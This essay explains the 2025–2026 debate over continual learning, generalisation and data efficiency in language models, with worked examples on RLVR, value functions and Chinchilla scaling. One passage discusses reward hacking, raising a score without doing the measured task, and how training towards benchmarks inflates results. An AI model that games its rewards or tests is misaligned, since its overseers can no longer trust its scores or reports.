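# Continual learning and the generalisation gap: whether deployment or scaling leads to superintelligence

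## How today's models learn, and the argument in dispute

Continual learning is the ability to gain lasting skills from a stream of experience while keeping the skills one already has. People do this in every job, but the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude hardly do it at all. Their developers stop training a model before releasing it, and the model may then answer millions of requests without learning anything lasting from them.

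Since mid-2025, researchers and commentators have argued over how much this matters. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, think superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work) will come from systems that learn on the job. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks existing training methods may be enough. To follow the argument, a reader needs to know how developers make a model and which steps change it.

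### From random numbers to a released model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit influences another. Under the strict definition in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a model learns only when its weights change.

At the start the weights are random. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, gives them useful values by way of a guessing game. The training software feeds the network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software then looks up which token did come next and computes a penalty, the loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token. A p of 0.1 costs about 2.3, a p of 0.5 about 0.7, and certainty costs nothing. Finally the software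 moves each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Over trillions of tokens the network picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these all improve its guesses. Training with more text, weights and computing power lowers the loss along a regular curve, and following this recipe is called scaling. Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), that companies love the recipe because it gives them a low-risk way to invest.

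Pretraining teaches a model to continue text rather than carry out tasks, so developers train it further. The most relevant later stage here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes one complete attempt, called a rollout, which can run to many thousands of steps, and a program grades the result. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the steps of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. In the plain version of the method that Sutskever described to Patel, a single grade at the end is the only signal for every step, so the model learns nothing from a long attempt until it has been graded.

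In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel treats this as a way of manufacturing data, in which the developer uses computing power to find good attempts and then trains the model to reproduce them. He says each task takes hundreds to thousands of rollouts. The procedure works only if the model sometimes succeeds on its own. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, the probability that 500 rollouts will contain at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, the probability drops to about 0.05%, and there is almost nothing to reinforce. Patel says this is why laboratories also need huge numbers of worked examples from human experts.

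Developers also tune models on people's ratings of their answers. This changes the weights too, and it too happens before release.

The developer then stops training and releases a frozen model, which uses the same weights for every user and every request. Praising or scolding the model in a chat doesn't change them. Transformer gives two good reasons for this practice. If feedback changed the weights directly, malicious users could teach a model to be racist. Well-meaning users would also do damage, because a network that trains on something new tends to lose earlier abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training on the new task changes the same weights that store the old skill.

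A few systems are exceptions to the rule. Google lets business customers train a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen Gemini model. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel points to Cursor Tab, a code editor feature that suggests the programmer's next edit and keeps learning from over 400 million requests a day. But all of those requests train it for the same task, predicting which suggestions people accept. No single user's work is enough to teach it anything specific to that user.

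### Monday's correction

A frozen model can still adapt to the material in its context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time, such as the user's instructions, documents and the conversation so far. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Amodei told Patel that an early model given a list of house prices and floor areas would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to new numbers, though badly. GPT-3's context window held about 2,000 tokens, and several companies now offer windows of one to two million.

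A model's answer is a function f(w, c) of its weights w and its context c. Training changes w, but using the model changes only c.

Suppose a bookkeeper has an AI assistant write the monthly accounts for a chain of bakeries. On Monday it lists the delivery vans as equipment. She tells it that the firm leases its vans, so they belong under rent. It corrects the report and gets the next six right, because her correction is now in the context and affects every word it generates. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation. The context is empty and the model's weights have not changed since release, so the assistant lists the vans as equipment again. The developer may keep Monday's transcript and train a later model on it, but that doesn't help her on Tuesday.

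Many assistants now have a memory that reduces this problem. The harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, saves a note ("vans are leased") in a separate database and adds it to the model's context the next day. The model then puts the vans in the right column. But its weights haven't changed, so if someone deletes the note, the old mistake returns.

Patel's complaint concerned something harder to put in a note than a fact about vans. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he described writing essays with a model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a person can.) The model's suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them himself and showed it the result. It then began to make good suggestions, but what it had picked up about his taste was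 "lost by the end of the session".

The weights and the context also store information very differently. Patel compared the two for Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights have room for about 0.075 bits per token of training text. Its KV cache, the working record of the context, takes up 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space rather than what the model retains, but they suggest why a model can quote a document in its context word for word while retaining most of its training text only in outline.

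### How the debate arose

Patel published that first essay on 2 June 2025. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, and he rated the models "5/10" at tasks such as tidying transcripts. It bothered him that they stayed at that level while his human editors kept improving. This is one user's experience with the models of that spring, on tasks where quality is a matter of taste, but the essay quickly drew replies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, went through it in detail and was less sceptical than Patel on many points.

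In an interview with Patel on 25 November 2025, Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people do, called this the fundamental problem, and concluded that the field was back in an "age of research". He also proposed thinking of superintelligence as a mind that can learn any job, rather than one that starts out knowing how to do them all.

Patel wrote two more essays on the subject in June 2026. In the first, dated 8 June, he argued that AI has advanced mainly through more and better data, and that models need vastly more data than people do to reach the same level of skill. In the second, he described the laboratories' bet that enough RLVR will produce a general problem-solver, and predicted that AI would later improve mainly through what it learns in use. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have independently reached a similar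 position. They founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as they explained on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

The two camps disagree less about whether machines will learn on the job than the tone of the debate suggests. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, though he doubted that much had to wait for it.

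### The argument in four premises

The four premises below are a reconstruction of the argument from what its supporters have said and written. Nobody in the debate has set it out as numbered premises, and probably nobody holds all of it in exactly this form.

1. **Models generalise worse than people.** To generalise is to perform well on cases that differ from those a system trained on. Sutskever holds this premise in its strongest form: he told Patel that models do it "dramatically worse than people". Amodei is the natural opponent, though he concedes part of it. He grants that models need far more text than any person reads, and calls that a real puzzle. But he told Patel that the puzzle probably doesn't matter, since a trained model adapts very well within its context, and since broader reinforcement learning should bring wider generalisation, as broader pretraining text did between GPT-1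 and GPT-2.

2. **What they lack is the ability to learn on the job.** This does not follow from the first premise. A model could generalise as well as any person and still start every morning from the same place. Patel is the main holder: in his 2025 essay he wrote that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and only secondarily for raw intelligence. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. For most useful tasks, he thought, something else was holding models back. In software engineering they could not yet match a person given three hours, and the usual reason was that they got confused or worked badly as agents.

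3. **More of the present training will not supply it.** Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI takes the opposite view, which Transformer quotes: keep scaling, and the result will be "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Patel's own version of this premise is milder than Sutskever's. In the second of his 2026 essays he credits RLVR with producing agents competent enough to be sent out to work in the first place, and he expects learning on the job to build on that.

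4. **So research must find it, and deployment will then carry AI to superintelligence.** There are two claims here, and they have somewhat different owners. Sutskever believes that some undiscovered principle of machine learning explains how people learn, and he imagines releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. The step from there to superintelligence through sheer breadth of use is more Patel's. Copies of one model would learn every job in the economy at once and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. When Patel asked whether this would set off an intelligence explosion, Sutskever committed himself only to rapid economic growth. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, rejected the order of events in another reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first, around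 early 2028, and then to speed up AI research so much that flexible learning on the job would arrive later the same year.

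## What it means to generalise worse than people

Sutskever's criticism that models generalise worse than people combines four claims. Any one could be true while the other three were false, and each would need a different test.

### Four claims in one phrase

Weak transfer means that practice at one skill does little to improve a related one. If training on skill A raises a learner's score on A by ΔA and its score on an untrained skill B by ΔB, transfer is the ratio ΔB/ΔA. The claim is that this ratio is lower for models than for people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this weakness but almost none of the others attributed to models. None of its chess skill carried over to draughts, but it hardly ever blundered in a simple position. It also needed neither large amounts of data nor a reward to practise against, because its engineers wrote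 in most of its chess knowledge by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

Unreliability on easy cases is a different fault, in which a system fails at things that anyone with its best skills would find trivial. One could measure it by taking a person and a model that solve the same share of hard problems and comparing their error rates on easy ones. An absent-minded mathematician might have only this fault. She picks up new fields by talking with colleagues and applies ideas from one field to another, but she drops minus signs.

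Another way to generalise worse is to have low sample efficiency, which means needing more examples or hours of practice to reach a given level of skill. A learner driver with only this weakness might take a hundred lessons where others take ten, but she would learn from her instructor's remarks alone and afterwards drive any car in any city without a mistake.

Finally, a model may need a checkable reward where a person needs only a mentor. Such a model improves when it gets a grade for each attempt, but not from demonstrations, explanations or comments. A headline writer with this weakness might learn what readers like from the click counts on twenty headlines, rarely make mistakes afterwards, and apply the lesson to email subject lines the same day. But she would learn nothing from her editor's explanation of what makes a headline good.

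In his interview with Sutskever, Patel asked separately why models need more data than people and why they are harder to teach. He pointed out that Sutskever's junior researchers learn to do research by talking with him and looking at his code, without anyone having to build them a sequence of graded tasks. He thought the difficulty of teaching models was closer to continual learning, though an assistant could learn well from a mentor and still forget everything it had learned overnight.

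Training methods have different faults, so it matters which claim is at issue. Pretraining needs a vast amount of text, but it needs no grader beyond the text itself, and what models learn from it transfers fairly broadly. Sutskever said that more pretraining made models better at everything, more or less uniformly.

### Two bugs and two students

In Sutskever's best-known example of unreliability, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises, but its fix introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model apologises again and brings back the first bug, and the two can keep alternating. Sutskever told Patel he wasn't sure how this was possible when the same models did well on difficult tests.

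Sutskever was speaking in November 2025, and his example probably no longer describes the ordinary behaviour of leading models. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Engineers could hardly work that way if the model kept undoing its own repairs. But the figure is self-reported and leaves out how often people had to send work back. Sutskever gave no failure rate for 2025 and nobody seems to have measured one since, so the loop may have disappeared or only become rare. The harness may also account for some of the improvement, because a coding agent can run a project's tests after every change and expose a returning bug before the programmer sees it. That makes the product more reliable without making the model generalise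 better.

Sutskever's two-students analogy is about transfer and the need for data. One student decides to become the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises the techniques. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel chose the second. Sutskever said models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set, generate variations, and train the models on all of them.

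A little algebra shows what the analogy supports. Suppose a contest score S depends on general ability g and hours of practice h:

S = g + k · log₁₀(h)

Here k is how much a tenfold increase in practice raises the score. If the two students get the same score, the second student's g must be higher by k · (log₁₀ 10,000 − log₁₀ 100) = 2k. The formula is only an illustration, but the same reasoning applies whenever practice raises scores, so a high score after very heavy practice is weak evidence of general ability.

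That point is about how to read scores, and doesn't show that the 10,000 hours made the first student narrow or explain where the second student's advantage came from. When Patel asked what the second student had before the 100 hours, Sutskever answered that some people have "it", and that he had known such a student when he was an undergraduate.

A laboratory can also give the model 10,000 hours of practice at everything, an option the first student lacks. Patel suggested two remedies to Sutskever. Developers could widen the training tasks, so that a model practises building good applications as well as winning contests. Or they could look for a method that lets a model learn from one kind of task and improve at others. Amodei expects broader reinforcement learning to bring wider generalisation, so in effect he expects the first remedy to lead eventually to the second.

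### Two explanations for the high scores

Sutskever offered two reasons why a model might do very well on tests and then perform poorly in use. The one he called more whimsical is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. They get better at the tasks they practise but less aware of everything else, so they fail at basic things.

His other explanation starts with the choice of training data. In pretraining nobody had to choose, because the answer was to use everything. Reinforcement learning requires someone to build each training task, and Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams doing this. Those teams want the next model to look good on release day. So they take inspiration from the tests on which it will be judged, which he thought happened inadvertently. Patel liked the idea that the real reward hacking was being done by the researchers. (Reward hacking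 is raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.)

The second explanation depends on weak transfer. If skill at test-like tasks carried over to ordinary work, training for the tests would do no harm, so Sutskever presented the choice of tasks and inadequate generalisation as working together. If reinforcement learning narrows models, as the first explanation holds, a model should get worse at some untrained tasks between the end of pretraining and release. If developers merely train towards the tests, the model should get no worse at anything, but its scores should drop on new tests that its developers haven't seen. Both effects could be present at once, and one disappointing experience with a chatbot isn't enough to distinguish them.

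### Value functions

Sutskever's one concrete suggestion for better training was to make more use of value functions. A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well the task is likely to end:

V(s) = the expected final reward, starting from situation s

Suppose a chess program learns from its own games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Under the plain method of reinforcement learning, the program gets its reward only after it has played the whole game, say fifty moves. If it lost, the training software makes all fifty moves less probable, including the good ones. If it gave away its queen on move 20 but won because the opponent blundered later, the software makes giving away the queen more probable. These errors average out over many thousands of games, which is one reason the method needs so many games.

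Now add a value function, which the program has learned by comparing earlier positions with how those games ended. Before move 20 it estimates a 0.6 chance of winning. The program leaves its queen undefended, the opponent takes it, and the estimate falls to 0.1. The training software takes the difference:

V(after) − V(before) = 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5

It can reduce the probability of that move without waiting for move 50 and without penalising the nineteen moves before it. Sutskever described the same effect in a longer task, where a model spends a thousand steps on one approach to a maths or programming problem and concludes that it leads nowhere. With a value function, that conclusion can count against the decision to try the approach, made a thousand steps earlier.

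A learner's own sense of how things are going might remove the need for a checkable reward. A teenager learning to drive, for example, feels at once that something is wrong when she drifts towards the kerb, and she steers back without an examiner having to grade the journey. Sutskever thinks this sense is very robust in people, with a few exceptions around addiction, and that it helps explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He concedes that evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement, so he puts more weight on mathematics and coding, which people still learn well even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared them.

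Sutskever also suspects that emotions are part of the human value function. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. This resembles a model that does well on tests and badly at work, but it is a single case recounted from memory, and an injury that removes emotion may damage other parts of decision-making too.

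Patel raised a practical doubt about value functions for language models, citing the paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paper suggested that there are so many possible attempts that a network may struggle to learn which half-finished ones are promising. In coding, a wrong idea is often a step towards the right one. Sutskever dismissed this doubt as a lack of faith in deep learning.

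A more basic difficulty is that the system has to learn its value function, which must be right in situations the system has never met. The teenager's sense of danger is useful because it works on streets she has never driven down. A network that generalises badly would also judge its own progress badly in unfamiliar situations. Sutskever seems to accept this. He said that anything one can do with a value function one can also do without it, just more slowly, and that the fundamental problem is still generalisation. So value functions could reduce the need for data and outside grading without improving transfer.

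### From test scores to economic effect

Sutskever's remaining evidence was AI's effect on the economy, which he said in November 2025 was "dramatically behind" what the test results would suggest. The inference is that if models could do at work what they do on tests, companies would be getting a great deal out of them, and since companies aren't, the skills must not carry over.

There are at least two other possible explanations. Adoption may be slow, since companies take time to buy a tool and reorganise around it. Or the models may lack context. A capable model will still get the accounts wrong if nobody has told it about the leased vans. If slow adoption is the obstacle, people who use the tools should gain a lot, and spending should climb steeply as use spreads. If missing context is the obstacle, the gains should be largest where the relevant information is in files the model can read.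 If the skills don't carry over, even committed users should gain little.

Software is the best place to check, because many programmers have adopted AI and their work leaves a public record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because someone who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. They followed the developers' output for 30 weeks. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Using all three raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

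Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. With the values they fitted, and human effort held constant, a stage that receives x times as much input produces roughly

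y = (0.75 · x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much output. Autocomplete raised lines of code to about 3.3 times their earlier level. The formula then predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the researchers observed 1.51. However large x becomes, y never exceeds about 1.59, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by less than 60%. The researchers themselves call the model highly stylised.

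These results count against the idea that even committed users gain little. They also rule out the simplest version of slow adoption, because the developers were already using the tools and the gains still shrank before release. Teams may instead be slow to change how they work. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer put much of the blame on workflows designed before AI, but he also told Eastwood that people have to step in on some tasks because AI isn't good at them. That second reason means Sutskever's worry could still apply. Teams review a model's code partly because they can't predict where it will contain a silly mistake. If the code were as dependable as a trusted colleague's, they could review less of it, so the model's unreliability may cause some of the human bottleneck.

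The study could overstate or understate the effect of AI agents. It is observational, and Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. To check whether people adopt new tools during busy periods, they ran the same analysis on two products without AI. The long-run increases in commits were zero and 23%, against 109% for the agents that work alongside the programmer. Their data on users of these agents end in December 2025, soon after Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5. The effect of Claude Code rose sharply with that release, so the figures may understate what the models of 2026 can do.

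More code has not obviously meant more useful software either. New apps became more common on the four marketplaces the researchers examined, especially Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

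Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from about 144% to 47%, partly because of price cuts. By the end of October, sales were running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO*).

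Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Companies that had tried the models and found them useless on real work would have cut back. The increase is therefore evidence that slow adoption was the main reason for the weak economic effect Sutskever saw in 2025. The evidence is limited because the models also improved during the year, and because revenue measures what customers pay rather than what they get done.

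OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cautions that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Growth then stalled, with annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) attributes this largely to the lukewarm reception of the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a figure of nearly $70 billion in September, which is hard to reconcile with the later one. Both relied on unnamed sources.) If AI were just spreading through the economy at its own pace, one disappointing model should not have stopped the growth. Buyers evidently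 respond to how good the models are, so slow adoption can't be the only explanation, although two months at one company is thin evidence.

The economic argument for poor generalisation is therefore much weaker than it was in November 2025, at least for software. But software is an unusually favourable case. Much of the context a programmer needs is in files that a model can read, so the missing-context explanation predicts early success there. So does the view that models succeed only at what they have practised, because programs can check code automatically, which makes coding ideal for reinforcement learning.

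## How much more data models need than people do

Low sample efficiency is the easiest claim in Sutskever's criticism to quantify. Patel tried to do so in his first essay of June 2026 for Dwarkesh Podcast. He assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million words or tokens by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he called the difference "close to a million fold".

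For most of that range, the division gives a smaller number:

10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion ÷ 200 million = 500,000

The ratio would reach a million only if a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, which is 75,000 and 200,000 times Patel's figure of 200 million words for a person. But that figure is generous, since at 2,000 words an hour it would take about 15 hours a day for 18 years to reach. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) treats 50 to 100 million tokens as comparable with the language a person may learn from, which would at least double the ratio. A ratio of 100,000 is a fair central estimate, and a million isn't absurd.

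The ratio compares only amounts of data, though, and models and people end up with different skills. A frontier model knows far more facts than any person. It is also better at predicting the next token, the task it trained on. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to do this better than people, according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on Gwern.net. So part of the extra data goes toward things that no person learns.

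One can avoid this problem by comparing the skills of models and people who have had similar amounts of language to learn from. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, about as many words as a child has encountered by the age of 13. The model got 45% right on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where guessing gets 50%. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test drawn from school exams, it got 27%, where guessing gets 25%. Most 13-year-olds would do much better. The model was small and had no training in answering questions, so these scores probably understate what it had learned. But they suggest that the gap would exist even if nobody had trained a model on trillions of tokens.

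A model can be worth training even if it needs far more data than a person does. Patel pointed out that a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. But an AI company pays to train a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Low sample efficiency is a bigger problem where there is little data to learn from, such as data on how a particular firm works.

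### Evolution as pretraining

The usual objection to Patel's comparison is that it includes only the data people receive after birth. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn may have more in common with a pretrained model than with a random network.

Patel answered that the genome is 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. (The genome is actually even smaller, since 3 billion base pairs at two bits each make 0.75 gigabytes.) It has no room for anything like a set of trained weights. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for the learning process, including the loss functions, which are the quantities the brain learns to reduce. People would then still have to do the equivalent of training within their own lifetimes.

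His answer limits how much a newborn can inherit, but not how much learning the inheritance saves. An inborn reward for novelty, for example, might need very little genetic information. Agent57, a game-playing system with such a reward, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari tests. Earlier systems had failed at some of these games because random play hardly ever scores a point. Agent57 still needed far more play than a person does, so curiosity can't fully explain why people need less data, but it shows that a compact rule can make otherwise hopeless tasks learnable.

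Sutskever observes that mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Inherited skill in those subjects is therefore very unlikely, but this doesn't rule out an inherited general method of learning, which is close to what Sutskever thinks the field has yet to discover.

### Counting what children see and hear

Children learn from more than words, and Patel estimated that counting all their sensory experience would bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the ratio of a model's training data to a child's drops to between 100 and 1,000.

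Measured in raw bits, a person can take in more data than a model. In 2006 Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. By the age of 12 a child has been awake for roughly 200 million seconds, so one eye has sent about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. At about four bits per token, 40 trillion tokens of text contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, less than a tenth as much.

However, most of what the eye sends is repetitive. Someone who spends an hour in front of a computer screen receives billions of bits but very little new information. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also points out that adding images to training has made little difference to how fast models improve with scale.

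Blind and deaf people provide better evidence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, estimates that vision accounts for more than 99% of incoming sensory data, yet people blind from birth are no less intelligent. Patel added that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still have fully general intelligence. So the quantity of sensory data probably isn't what makes people learn so quickly. But blind children still handle objects, move around and talk to people who answer, so people may still need some sensory experience, and a little of the right kind may be more useful than a large amount of visual data.

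### What players bring to a new game

Prior knowledge is a more serious objection, because experimenters can take some of it away and measure the effect. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple browser game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They redrew the game in several ways that hid what things were but kept the shortest route to the door the same. For each version they recruited 120 new players, told them nothing about the goal and gave them up to 30 minutes.

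| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
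| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

The general assumptions mattered more than the specific ones. Players lost less time when they couldn't recognise a key than when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects. In the last version they moved about almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

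This game was too large for the learning programs of the time, but the researchers had also made a smaller one that a program could solve. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million in both versions. Hiding the cues cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Prior knowledge thus explains a good part of the difference, and more than this drop shows, because players of the disguised game could still use what they knew about gravity, space and arrow keys. The remaining 600-fold gap could come from that knowledge, from a better way of learning, or from the weakness of a 2018 program.

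Patel answers the prior-knowledge objection by arguing that language models have prior knowledge too. Pretraining gives a model more knowledge of programming than most programmers have, so it should be able to learn one more skill from as few examples as an educated adult needs. But he says developers pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes. His evidence is job advertisements from companies that sell such data, with separate listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files and people who write realistic securities filings. These advertisements show how much data laboratories buy, which may be much more than a model needs. A company that wants near-perfect reliability within the quarter might hire a hundred experts when twenty would eventually be enough.

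### New skills in context

Pretraining also gives a model a much quicker way to pick up new skills. A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once. It can adopt the conventions of a codebase within a session, or learn an invented notation from a single example. Those who think the gap is overstated say the fair comparison is between an educated adult and a pretrained model, each learning something new.

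*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists other matched comparisons in which networks do about as well as living learners. In one, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared what they learned to see with what a network learned from similar views. In another, a model learned to translate a language it had not seen before from a single grammar book. A third compares the number of games AlphaZero played against itself with the number that all professionals in history have played. This favours the machine, since no single professional has played more than a small fraction of those games.

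In-context learning shows that networks can learn from a few examples. But models need trillions of tokens of training to acquire this ability, while a person acquires it in a childhood. In-context learning therefore narrows the gap between models and people in the data needed to learn one more skill, but not in the data needed for their whole education. It also works best for knowledge that fits into text, such as a grammar book or a manual, where somebody has already written a good summary. Much of what an apprentice learns has never been written down.

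### Could a large enough model catch up?

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, against perhaps 5 trillion weights in a frontier model by Patel's estimate. If a synapse does roughly the work of a weight, some of the human advantage may come from size alone. Patel replied that even infinite size would reduce the data a model needs only about tenfold. He took this from the formula for the loss in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

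L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even the best possible model would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little data, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to more than 400 training runs.

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing power. Training uses about 6 × N × D operations, so 1% more weights means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra weights shrink the size penalty by a% of itself, and the missing tokens raise the data penalty by b% of itself. At the best split the two effects cancel:

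a · A/Nᵃ = b · B/Dᵇ

The size penalty is then b/a times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + b/a) · B/Dᵇ. Now let the number of weights grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, so the developer can cut the data from D to some smaller amount D′, until the data penalty alone is as large as both penalties were before:

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) · B/Dᵇ

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this gives about 8.5, but those constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b had made the fit worse. Their values, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, reduce the saving to about 7.1. A separate fit to another body of web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained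 Language Models* (2023), puts both a and b at about 0.353 and also gives 7.1.

The derivation assumes that the model started with the best balance of size and data. Commercial models usually don't, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B trained on more than 200 tokens per weight, about ten times the Chinchilla ratio, so its size penalty is relatively large and unlimited weights would save more data. According to the formula, they would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 15 with the original unrounded constants and 33 with the corrected ones. These figures are rough because Meta used different data from the Chinchilla researchers. Patel's factor of ten is therefore too low for models like this one. With the larger saving, an infinitely large Llama would still need about 450 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what a person gets.

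Researchers have measured nothing close to a model of infinite size, and the formula is least accurate for models that are large relative to their data. Besiroglu and colleagues had to leave five runs out of their main fit. These runs had the least data for their size, fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models that had used similar computing power. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) checked the original work and found its advice on dividing a budget between size and data to be sound. But that advice concerns models close to the runs behind the formula, while Patel's argument extends the formula far beyond them.

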